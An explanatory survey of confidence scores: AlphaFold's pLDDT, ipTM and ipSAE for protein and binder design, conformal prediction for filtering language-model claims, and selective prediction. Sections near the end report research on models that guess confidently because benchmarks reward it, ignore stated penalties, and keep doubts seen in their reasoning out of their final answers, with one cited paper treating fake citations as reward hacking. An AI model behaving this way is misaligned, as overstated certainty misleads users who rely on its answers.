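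These are disagreements between two scores, and some may not be AlphaFold's mistakes. Sarti and Cazals had no reliable labels for measuring their own score's accuracy. Williams and colleagues also looked at confident regions with little packing, which are most often long helices that stick out from the rest of the protein. They think most of these regions can be explained, for example as parts that sit in a membrane or fold only when they bind a partner.

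Proteins that switch between two folds are difficult for any score of this kind. The lDDT compares a prediction with one experimental structure, so the same prediction can score well against one fold and poorly against the other, and a single pLDDT can't be accurate for both. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found a related case when they compared pTM with the measured TM-score for 151 long chains. The correlation was 0.84, but for one chain the predicted score was far too high. AlphaFold's structure for that chain looked like a plausible alternative shape of the protein, so the prediction may have been right even though it didn't match the experiment.

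Small changes to a sequence can also expose confident errors. Sarti and Cazals cite a study that altered five residues in ways that should have made little biological difference. These changes could drastically change AlphaFold 2's predicted structure, yet its confidence often stayed about the same.

When a mutation does matter, pLDDT may give no sign of it. In *CONFIDE*, Gao, He and colleagues (2025) studied mutations that make the protein BTK resistant to the drug fenebrutinib. Across these mutations, the rank correlation between pLDDT and the change in how strongly the drug binds was only 0.03, so the score was almost no help in identifying which mutations affect binding most.

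Gao and colleagues propose an alternative score that combines pLDDT with a measure of how a model's internal numbers change as it removes noise from a structure. For the BTK mutations, its rank correlation was 0.83. For complexes held together by molecular glues, small molecules that make two proteins stick to each other, the rank correlation with the actual error was 0.73 for the new score and 0.42 for pLDDT. Models like AlphaFold 3 seem to contain information about their errors that their confidence heads don't use.

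### Predicting whether a designed protein will work

Protein designers often use AlphaFold's scores to decide which candidates to make. The scores estimate how closely a predicted structure would match an experimental one, but designers want to know whether a design will succeed in the laboratory.

Garcia, Dixit and Rocklin (2026), in *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success*, collected 614 designed proteins from 11 studies. All the designs came from older, physics-based software, so nobody had selected them for high AlphaFold scores. A design counted as a success if bacteria produced it and the protein dissolved, stayed as single molecules and had the intended mix of helices and strands. Of the 614 designs, 269 met this standard. Most of the failures were insoluble or clumped together.

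After removing 44 designs whose structures were already in the Protein Data Bank, the researchers tested several confidence scores on the remaining 570. AUROC ranged from 0.60 for AlphaFold 3's pLDDT to 0.72 for ESMFold's pLDDT. ESMFold is a predictor that needs only a single sequence. Combining all the scores did no better than using ESMFold's pLDDT alone.

The training data are a likely explanation. The Protein Data Bank contains proteins that researchers could produce, purify and study, so a confidence head trained on it is given few or no examples of proteins that clump together or never fold. Its score estimates how accurate a prediction would be if researchers could obtain a structure, but many designs fail before that point.

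Garcia and colleagues also found no pLDDT threshold that worked across fold types. Failed designs with easily predicted folds often scored higher than successful designs with difficult ones. A designer can still use the score to rank candidates with the same fold. Even across all folds, keeping the top half by pLDDT raised the success rate from 39% to 57%. But this means about 21% of the rejected half would have worked, so the filter discards roughly a quarter of the successes.

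### Predicting whether a designed protein will bind

Many protein designers want to make a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target such as a receptor on a cell. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* (Overath and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of scores for binders, covering 3,766 designs that laboratories had tested against 15 targets. The researchers predicted every complex again with AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1, an open model similar to AlphaFold 3, and extracted more than 200 features from each design.

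They compared the features by average precision. To calculate it, an analyst goes down a ranked list of designs, notes at each true binder what share of the designs so far are binders, and averages these shares. A random order scores about the same as the share of binders in the whole list. The best single feature was ipSAE, a modified form of ipTM calculated from AlphaFold 3's output. Its average precision was 1.4 times that of ipAE, a common score based on the average PAE between the two proteins. Adding physical measurements, such as how well the two surfaces fit together, improved the predictions further. Results varied by target.

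The ipSAE score corrects a flaw in how ipTM averages errors. *Rēs ipSAE loquunt* (Dunbrack, 2025) points out that ipTM often rises when users delete disordered regions from the input, even though the predicted interface stays the same. This happens because ipTM averages over every residue in the other chain, including those far from the interface.

Suppose two chains each have 100 ordered residues that fit together well and 100 disordered ones. When the structures are aligned on a good residue in the first chain, the ordered residues in the second might contribute 0.9 each and the disordered ones 0.05 each. The ipTM would then be about 0.48, compared with about 0.9 without the disordered regions. If only one chain has a disordered region, ipTM can stay high, because the formula uses the best alignment and can average over the fully ordered chain. Dunbrack shows this with two human proteins,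 KRAS and RAF1. Their ipTM stayed at 0.9 when he added only the disordered part of RAF1.

To avoid the problem, ipSAE counts only pairs of residues whose PAE is below a cut-off and adjusts the distance scale *d*₀ to the number that remain. It therefore summarizes the interface better, but it still measures AlphaFold's confidence in how the proteins fit together, not how strongly they bind.

The meaning of a score therefore still depends on the target. *Multiobjective VHH discovery through integrated high-throughput screening and AlphaFold3-guided structural prioritization* reports a test on small antibodies against snake toxins, in which an ipTM above 0.8 counted as a prediction of binding. In one set, 35 of the 36 antibodies predicted to bind did so. In another, AlphaFold 3 predicted that 22 antibodies would bind one toxin but not a second, and the prediction was correct for only one of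 them. Many antibodies that did bind also scored below the threshold.

*ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared several predictors on a large set of tested designs that had not been filtered with AlphaFold. Each predictor's top 1% of designs by ipTM contained a largely different group of true binders, and no predictor was best for every target. This suggests that combining predictors should help.

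*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) supports this with a re-analysis of 3,532 of Overath and colleagues' designs, of which 391 were binders. Averaged over 13 targets, AlphaFold 3's ipSAE had an average precision of 0.55, compared with 0.62 for the best newer model, ESMFold2-Fast, and 0.66 for a combination of three newer models. The size of the improvement over AlphaFold 3 is uncertain because there were only 13 targets (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26).

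Shanehsazzadeh then tested the combined score on new proteins. Anthropic's Claude models designed 1,320 proteins to bind 15 targets, using the score to choose among candidates. Two laboratories found that 354 of them bound. On the 13 targets with enough data, ranking the designs by score gave an average precision of 0.52, compared with 0.31 for a random order. This probably understates the score's value, because Claude had already discarded the low-scoring candidates.

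The score did little to predict which targets would fail. None of the 90 designs for MBP, a bacterial protein, bound to it, and only 3 of 90 bound to BBF-14, an artificial protein. The median scores for these two targets were between 0.68 and 0.70. The median was 0.72 for VEGF-A, a human growth factor, and 54 of its 90 designs bound. Among the designs that bound, higher scores were only weakly associated with tighter binding (rank correlation 0.16).

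## What does conformal prediction guarantee?

Conformal prediction turns a confidence score into a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The score doesn't have to be calibrated, and the method works with any model. It requires examples with known answers, and the chosen rate is an average over many cases. Since 2024, researchers have adapted the method to text from language models, where it removes doubtful claims or makes them vaguer.

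### Split conformal prediction

The standard version, split conformal prediction, starts with a trained model and a calibration set, a collection of cases with known answers that the developers kept out of training. Suppose a model gives a probability to each option of a multiple-choice question, and its user accepts an error rate of 10%. With 99 calibration questions, the procedure is:

1. For each calibration question, compute a score for how badly the correct option fits the model's prediction, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave it.
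2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new question, compute the score of every option and return all those at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 15%. When the model assigns four options probabilities of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, the set contains the first two. When it assigns one option 95%, the set contains only that option. When it assigns the four options 30%, 28%, 24% and 18%, the set contains all four.

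With *n* calibration cases and an error rate of α, the threshold is the score in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. At a 10% error rate, setting a threshold requires at least nine calibration cases. With fewer, the prediction set has to include every option.

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. This holds if they are all random draws from the same source. The new question's correct option is still unknown, but if there are no ties, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when placed among the 99 calibration scores. The set contains the correct option whenever that score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, which means its rank is 90 or lower. The probability of this is 90/100.

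Coverage, the rate at which the set contains the truth, is at least 1 − α. If no scores are tied, it is also at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). With 99 cases and α = 0.1, these limits are 90% and 91%, and coverage is exactly 90% because 100 × 0.9 is a whole number. With 100 cases, the threshold would be the 91st smallest score and coverage would be 91/101, or about 90.1%.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the score. If the scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, the threshold would be about 0.9 and each option would have a 90% chance of entering the set. Coverage would still be 90%, but the average set would contain 3.6 of the four options. A score with good discrimination produces small sets, and conformal prediction can't make up for poor discrimination.

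### An average over cases

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new questions. Someone who draws 99 unusually easy calibration questions will set the threshold too low. If the questions are independent, the true coverage varies between calibration sets of this size with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so it will usually be between 84% and 96%.

The average can also hide large differences between types of question. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, and the sets contain the truth for 98% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones. Overall coverage is

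0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%,

so the guarantee holds. A user with a hard question who takes 90% as the chance that this particular set is right will be badly misled.

Statisticians call the overall rate marginal coverage and the rate for a particular kind of case conditional coverage. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) notes that a method can guarantee exact coverage for every possible input only if it makes strong assumptions about the data or returns sets too large to be useful. A method can, however, guarantee coverage for groups chosen in advance. The simplest way is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group, which requires enough labelled cases in every one.

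AlphaFold's errors show why coverage within groups matters. Suppose a biologist wants to draw a sphere around each predicted alpha carbon so that 90% of the spheres contain the atom's experimental position. Based on Terwilliger and colleagues' comparison with crystal structures, a radius of about 2 Å would achieve this for residues with a pLDDT above 90. The same radius would cover only 78% of residues with a pLDDT of 80 to 90, 67% of those from 70 to 80, and 23% of those below 70. Overall coverage would still be about 86%, because most residues scored above 90. Calibrating each pLDDT band separately would give the lower bands larger spheres, with a radius above 3.5 Å for residues below 70.

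Predictions for residues in the same protein tend to be right or wrong together, so these residues are not exchangeable with residues in a new protein. A formal guarantee would also have to allow for this. One solution is to calibrate on one randomly chosen residue from each protein. The guarantee would then apply to a randomly chosen residue in a new protein.

### Deleting claims from an answer

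An assistant that writes a paragraph has no fixed list of options, and a set of alternative paragraphs would not help the user much. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids this problem by treating a single answer as the set of possibilities compatible with it. The statement that Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky is compatible with every birthplace in Kentucky, and an empty answer is compatible with anything. Removing claims from an answer therefore works like adding options to a set.

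In their experiments, GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims. To score a claim, the researchers generate five more answers to the same prompt and count how many contain it. They label the claims in the calibration answers true or false by hand. For each of these answers, a program finds the threshold that would remove every false claim.

Suppose an answer has five claims with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and the claims at 0.70 and 0.30 are false. To remove both false claims, the threshold has to be above 0.70, which also removes the true claim at 0.60. The program finds this threshold for every calibration answer, sorts the thresholds and takes the usual quantile, which is again the 90th smallest for 99 answers and a 10% error rate. GPT-4 then merges the claims that pass the threshold into a new paragraph.

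The guarantee is that, on average, at least 90% of filtered answers will contain no false claims. This is stricter than requiring 90% of claims to be true, since an answer with 19 true claims and one false claim counts as a failure.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 prompts from each of three datasets. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering out around half of the claims raised this share to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, filtering out a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, filtering out about a tenth produced a similar gain.

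The researchers also split each dataset in half 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. Each half had only 25 answers. The results were very close to the target on average, but their standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points.

The guarantee also depends on who labels the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto did it themselves because they had found many errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. Later studies needed thousands of labelled answers and mostly used language models to label them. For their medical questions, Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check whether a reference answer supported each claim, and another language model had written many of the reference answers. A 90% guarantee then means that GPT-3.5-Turbo would label no claim as unsupported in 90% of answers.

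### Different thresholds for different questions

Cherian and colleagues tested the single threshold on thousands of biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, grouped by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Errors were much more common for obscure people, probably because the model had seen less text about them in training. Replacing the single threshold with one that depends on features of the prompt and the answer brought coverage close to the target in every group. The filter then kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

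They also tried to score claims better by training a combination of four existing scores to keep as many claims as possible on a collection of medical questions called MedLFQA. At a target of 90%, the average share of claims kept rose from 24% to 39%.

Even then, the filter deleted most of the text, so Cherian and colleagues let the probability vary instead. Their method aims to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer and reports the probability that the filtered answer contains no errors. When GPT-3.5-Turbo explained how often people need a shingles vaccine, filtering to a 90% guarantee would have removed almost everything, but lowering the guarantee to 63% kept nearly the whole answer. Across the medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and were well calibrated. The method therefore gives a confidence score for a whole answer, fitted to labelled errors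 and tested on held-out questions.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the threshold to each prompt without defining groups in advance. The method trains a small network to predict from the prompt how strict the threshold should be, then divides each claim's score by this prediction and calibrates as usual. The overall guarantee doesn't depend on the network's accuracy, because the network is fixed before calibration begins.

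The test used long answers from Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, in eight categories, with a target coverage of 80%. Coverage ranged from 65% for artworks to 88% for films with a single threshold, and from 78% to 81% with the adaptive threshold.

The adaptive version distributed the deletions more sensibly but hardly reduced their number. Both versions removed more than 80% of all claims, including about 81% of the correct ones, even though the target allowed one answer in five to contain an error. They couldn't do better because the underlying scores were too weak at identifying false claims. The best score had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.24, compared with 0.14 for random scores.

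### Combining several models' scores

A single mistake can have a large effect on Mohri and Hashimoto's threshold, because each calibration answer contributes only the highest score among its false claims. If several of these scores are very high, the threshold rises and removes many true claims from later answers.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the scores of all the retained claims. Three language models estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the method takes a weighted average of their estimates. It then ranks the claims from most to least probable and keeps them for as long as the product of their probabilities stays at or above a threshold. For claims at 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.80, the products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.73, so a threshold of 0.90 keeps the first three. If the estimates were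 perfect and the claims independent, the product would be the chance that all the retained claims are true. Neither condition holds in practice, so the threshold has to come from calibration, which Noh and colleagues do separately for each group of questions.

They compared three methods on the MedLFQA answers. All three came within about a percentage point of each target, but they kept very different shares of the claims:

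| Target: answers with no false claims | One threshold for all answers | Threshold based on features of the question and answer | Three models' scores combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

A filter that keeps 2% of the claims and one that keeps 50% can therefore have the same guarantee. These percentages are also hard to compare between papers, because they depend heavily on how researchers score and label the claims. Cherian and colleagues reported that their baseline, which used Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score, kept 24% of claims on the same collection of questions at the same 90% target.

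### When the questions change

Suppose a developer calibrates a filter on the mix of 80% easy and 20% hard questions described earlier, and users later start asking equal numbers of each. The calibration cases are then no longer exchangeable with the new ones. If coverage stays at 98% for easy questions and 58% for hard ones, overall coverage falls from 90% to 78%, although neither the model nor the filter has changed.

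One remedy is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new questions. Hard questions are now 2.5 times as common as in the calibration set, and easy ones 0.625 times as common. Each hard calibration case should therefore count four times as much as an easy one when the developer recomputes the threshold. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) take this general approach in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, weighting calibration cases by their similarity to the new prompt.

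A real assistant's developer doesn't know these proportions, and they keep changing. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoFact*, estimate them continuously from the incoming prompts and answers. Their method needs no labels for the new answers, which is important because an assistant rarely learns whether its answers were right. They tested it with a target of 90% on MedLFQA and on biographies, gradually changing the mix of questions:

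| Method | Medical answers with no false claims | Medical claims kept | Biographies with no false claims | Biography claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all answers | 81.1% | 91.2% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Threshold based on features of the question and answer | 94.0% | 38.9% | 72.4% | 91.0% |
| CoFact | 89.5% | 71.5% | 89.6% | 74.8% |

CoFact came closest to the target on both datasets, but its guarantee is weaker than the original one. Hu and colleagues prove that the long-run error rate approaches the target as the number of questions and the calibration set grow, though more slowly when the questions change faster. This doesn't guarantee the error rate at any given moment. When calibrated on the earlier half of a set of real conversations and tested on the later half, CoFact fell short of the target for the first 50 steps and came close to it only after about 150.

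The proof also assumes that the chance of an error in a given answer to a given prompt stays the same, and that no kind of question becomes far more common than it was in the calibration set. Reweighting can't help with a subject that is missing from the calibration set.

Reweighting can also make a filter remove many more claims. In another experiment, Noh and colleagues calibrated their filter on easy medical questions and tested it on hard ones. The target coverage was 90%, but actual coverage was between 82% and 88%, depending on the group. Reweighting raised it to between 89% and 94%, but in the group with the lowest original coverage, the share of claims kept fell from 55% to 27%.

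### Is a filtered answer still useful?

In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 had to find the value of i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It correctly worked out that the first and last terms equal i, but it made a sign error in the middle term and gave a total of 3i instead of i. The filter removed the false step and the wrong total, leaving the user with two true equations but no final answer.

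*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual measure of success hides such failures. It counts an answer as factual if it contains no false claims, so an empty answer always passes. Suppose a filter empties 60 of 100 answers, and 30 of the other 40 are free of errors. The filter scores 90%, although a quarter of the non-empty answers contain a false claim. The paper proposes also reporting how many answers are not empty, how many of those are factual, and how many contain enough correct information to answer the question.

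They applied these measures to models that had been given documents containing the information they needed (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). The documents improved the original answers, and the filter kept more true claims when the model scoring them was also shown the documents. Small models trained to judge whether a text supports a statement scored claims at least as well as much larger language models. But at high targets the filter still removed most of the true claims and left many answers empty.

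The guarantee also failed when the calibration data didn't match the answers being filtered. Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of factual answers could then fall below the target, especially for mathematics. A developer who replaces an assistant's underlying model may therefore need new calibration data.

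The researchers also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of factual answers fell well below the target. Adding false claims to the calibration set at the same rate restored the guarantee, but the filter left many more answers empty because the scores couldn't separate the new false claims from true ones. When the calibration set contained too few false claims, the filter still missed its target. Inputs chosen to defeat the filter could make it perform even worse.

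### Making claims vaguer

Deleting claims works badly when the answer is a single fact, because deleting it leaves no answer. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme instead replace an uncertain claim with a less specific one. For example, if a model is unsure which US city has the largest population and most often answers Los Angeles, the method might produce "a coastal city", which is true of the correct answer, New York.

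The method samples 100 answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds similar ones until the set accounts for a chosen share of the samples. GPT-4o then writes a statement that fits the answers in the set but not the others. A larger set leads to a vaguer statement. The method uses labelled questions to determine how large the share must be to reach a given accuracy.

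The calibration uses Learn Then Test, a method related to conformal prediction, because a language model's successive rewrites don't always become more reliable as they become vaguer. It also gives a different guarantee, that with high probability over the choice of calibration questions, the average error rate is below a chosen limit. This accounts for the risk of an unlucky calibration set, but the limit still applies to the average over questions.

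When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model first answered Kyiv, which is wrong. A first rewrite, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong. Dropping "central or eastern" made it correct.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult for GPT-4. When its answers were vague enough, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was correct more often than GPT-4o, which answered 38% correctly. The comparison favours Llama because its answers only had to be relevant and consistent with the correct answer, while GPT-4o had to name the exact person, place or date.

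The researchers also measured how much information each answer contained, using a model's estimate of how surprising the answer would be to someone who had read only the question. The amount fell steadily as the answers became vaguer and more accurate. Whether the added accuracy is worth the lost information depends on the user. An answer that gives only the country Litman came from is useful to someone who wants to know that, but not to someone looking for her birth certificate.

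## When should a model decline to answer?

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and declines otherwise. Coverage here is the share of questions that the model answers, which differs from its meaning in conformal prediction. Selective risk is the error rate among the model's answers.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and declining earns 0. If *p* is the probability that the answer is correct, answering earns on average

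*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3,

which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. For a penalty of *L* points, the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*). That makes it 50% for a penalty of 1, 90% for a penalty of 9, and zero when wrong answers cost nothing.

This is a case of a rule that Chow (1970) described in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, under which a model declines whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining. Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the share of cases declined at each confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 79% adds only answers with a 20% to 21% chance of being wrong, so adding up the expected errors from each such step gives the error rate without any labelled answers.

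Both results assume that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold falls. Suppose a model answers ten questions, and its fifth, eighth and tenth most confident answers are wrong.

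| Answers given | Coverage | Selective risk | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4 | 40% | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| Top 7 | 70% | 14% | 5 | 3 |
| Top 9 | 90% | 22% | 5 | 1 |
| All 10 | 100% | 30% | 4 | −2 |

If the confidence scores were random, the risk would average 30% at every level of coverage. The best place to stop depends on the penalty. With a penalty of 3, the model should give only four answers.

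Like AUROC, the curve depends only on how the score ranks the answers, so a developer with labelled examples can choose a good threshold even if the score is badly calibrated.

Without labelled examples, the developer has to apply the 75% threshold directly to the model's score, so calibration matters. Suppose a model gives 99% to answers that are really 80% likely to be correct and 5% to answers that are 60% likely. The model is very poorly calibrated, but it still makes the right decision on every answer at the 75% threshold. If the penalty fell to 1, the threshold would be 50%, and the model would wrongly decline every answer in the second group.

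To decide well when to decline, a model needs to rank its right answers above its wrong ones, and good calibration doesn't ensure that it will. Models A and B from the first section are both perfectly calibrated. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Model A's confidence of 70% is always too low to justify answering, so it declines all 20 questions and scores 0. Model B answers the ten questions on which it has 90% confidence, gets nine right and scores 6. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* found on a large multiple-choice exam that well-calibrated language models don't necessarily give their wrong answers lower confidence than their right ones.

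### Guaranteeing an error rate

Often nobody can say how much harm a wrong answer would do, but a user can name an error rate they would accept. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes how to find a confidence threshold that meets that target with high probability.

Their method sorts held-out labelled cases by confidence and tries a series of thresholds. If a threshold accepts *m* cases, of which *k* are errors, the method calculates the highest true error rate *b* that is still plausible, by solving

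Σⱼ C(*m*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, for *j* from 0 to *k*.

The left side is the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors if the true rate were *b*, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With δ at 5%, zero errors in 300 accepted cases give a limit of about 1%, and three errors give about 2.6%. The method looks for the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping this limit below the target. Trying several thresholds raises the chance that one passes by luck, so the method divides δ among them.

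Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories with an error rate of about 6.5%. With a target of 1%, it answered 79% of new images and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96% and got 4.9% wrong. They set δ at 0.1%. The guarantee at the 1% target looks overstated, because the network made about 31 errors on some 3,900 accepted held-out images, and the formula gives a limit of about 1.5% for those counts.

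A conformal guarantee covers all questions, including those for which a filter leaves an empty answer, while Geifman and El-Yaniv's covers only the questions the model answers. Their guarantee also holds with high probability over the choice of held-out cases, while the standard conformal rate is an average over possible calibration sets. Both guarantees are averages over questions and require new questions to come from the same source as the labelled ones.

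### When confidence takes only a few values

A threshold can only separate answers that have different scores. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B, an open model, to classify short texts and state its confidence. On one dataset, the model used only eight different confidence scores and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Declining 23.6% of the cases gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. Reaching 98% accuracy meant declining 39.7% of the cases, because there was no threshold in between.

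This also distorts comparisons between methods. Researchers often summarise a method by the area under its accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the remaining answers against the share declined. By convention, accuracy is 100% when a model declines everything. Model A has the same confidence for every answer, so its curve has only two points: 70% accuracy with nothing declined and 100% with everything declined. A straight line between them gives an area of 0.85, as if Model A could gradually remove its errors by declining more answers. A stepped line stays at 70% until everything is declined and gives 0.70, which is what declining at random would achieve.

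Merdjanovska and colleagues computed both versions for five methods, averaged over four datasets:

| Source of the confidence score | Area with straight lines (rank) | Area with steps (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Stated confidence, with two guesses requested | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Average stated confidence over four samples | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
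| Probability of the answer's token | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

The method that ranked first with straight lines ranked last with stepped lines. Stepped lines are correct because no user can set a threshold between two values that never occur.

The researchers also produced finer scores by averaging over the probabilities that the model gave to each possible digit, instead of using only the score it wrote, such as "95". With these finer scores, the model had to decline only 28.1% of cases in the same dataset to reach 98% accuracy. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

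### Why benchmarks reward guessing

Most language model benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore zero, which makes Chow's threshold zero too. Any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than declining.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently. In their account, learning to predict text leaves a model prone to errors on arbitrary facts that appear rarely in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this training. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but developers choose between models partly by benchmark scores, and declining lowers those scores. Nine of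 the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined graded answers as simply right or wrong.

The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

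Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question, for example by telling the model that it loses 3 points for each wrong answer and should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. One model can then do well at every penalty by adjusting how often it declines. If the penalty is hidden, the model can't make that adjustment, and the grader's penalty determines whether declining more often raises or lowers its score. When the prompt told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had come from declining rather than from being less able to answer correctly.

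The researchers also tested a safeguard on four leading models, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, which would discourage a developer from using it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30.

### Does stating the penalty work?

The four models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. Without the safeguard, all of them had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found similar failures in 11 leading models with penalties of up to 100. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models still answered almost every question even when the penalty was so high that the best policy was to decline often.

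Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, looked for the cause in 12 versions of four small open models. The models reacted to the wording of the prompt rather than to the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

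Poor knowledge of their own accuracy doesn't fully explain this. Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct and asked them whether to give it. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon had each model judge whether its own answer was correct, used labelled questions to convert that judgement to a probability, and compared the probability with the threshold. This clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50%, but at 75% it did worse than the instruction when the labelled questions came from a different dataset.

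These results weaken the case for stated penalties as a quick fix, but they don't refute the argument about incentives. Optimising a model for right-or-wrong tests does little to teach it to respond to a penalty in the prompt. How much the incentive contributes is still unclear. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but don't separate them experimentally. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so an assistant also has to judge how serious an error would be.

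### Reasoning models and questions without an answer

Some questions have no correct answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram when the user hasn't given the dog's weight. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with missing information, false premises or answers that nobody knows. They tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 and counted a response as declining if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem.

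Larger models were hardly better at declining unanswerable questions. Reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, were worse. Two of them declined such questions 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were developed from. This happened even in mathematics, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. Letting one model reason more raised its accuracy further but left its ability to decline the same or made it worse.

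Doubts often appeared in the intermediate steps but not in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable, but this is missing from their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training reward, which favours definite answers. If so, training creates the same incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe in benchmarks. A prompt listing when to decline helped both kinds of model.

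### Results for 2026 models

AA-Omniscience is a test of expert-level factual questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It adds a point for each right answer, subtracts a point for each wrong one, and gives no penalty for declining, so a model should answer whenever its confidence is above 50%. Net scores range from −100 to 100. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. By spring 2026 the best score was 33, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*.

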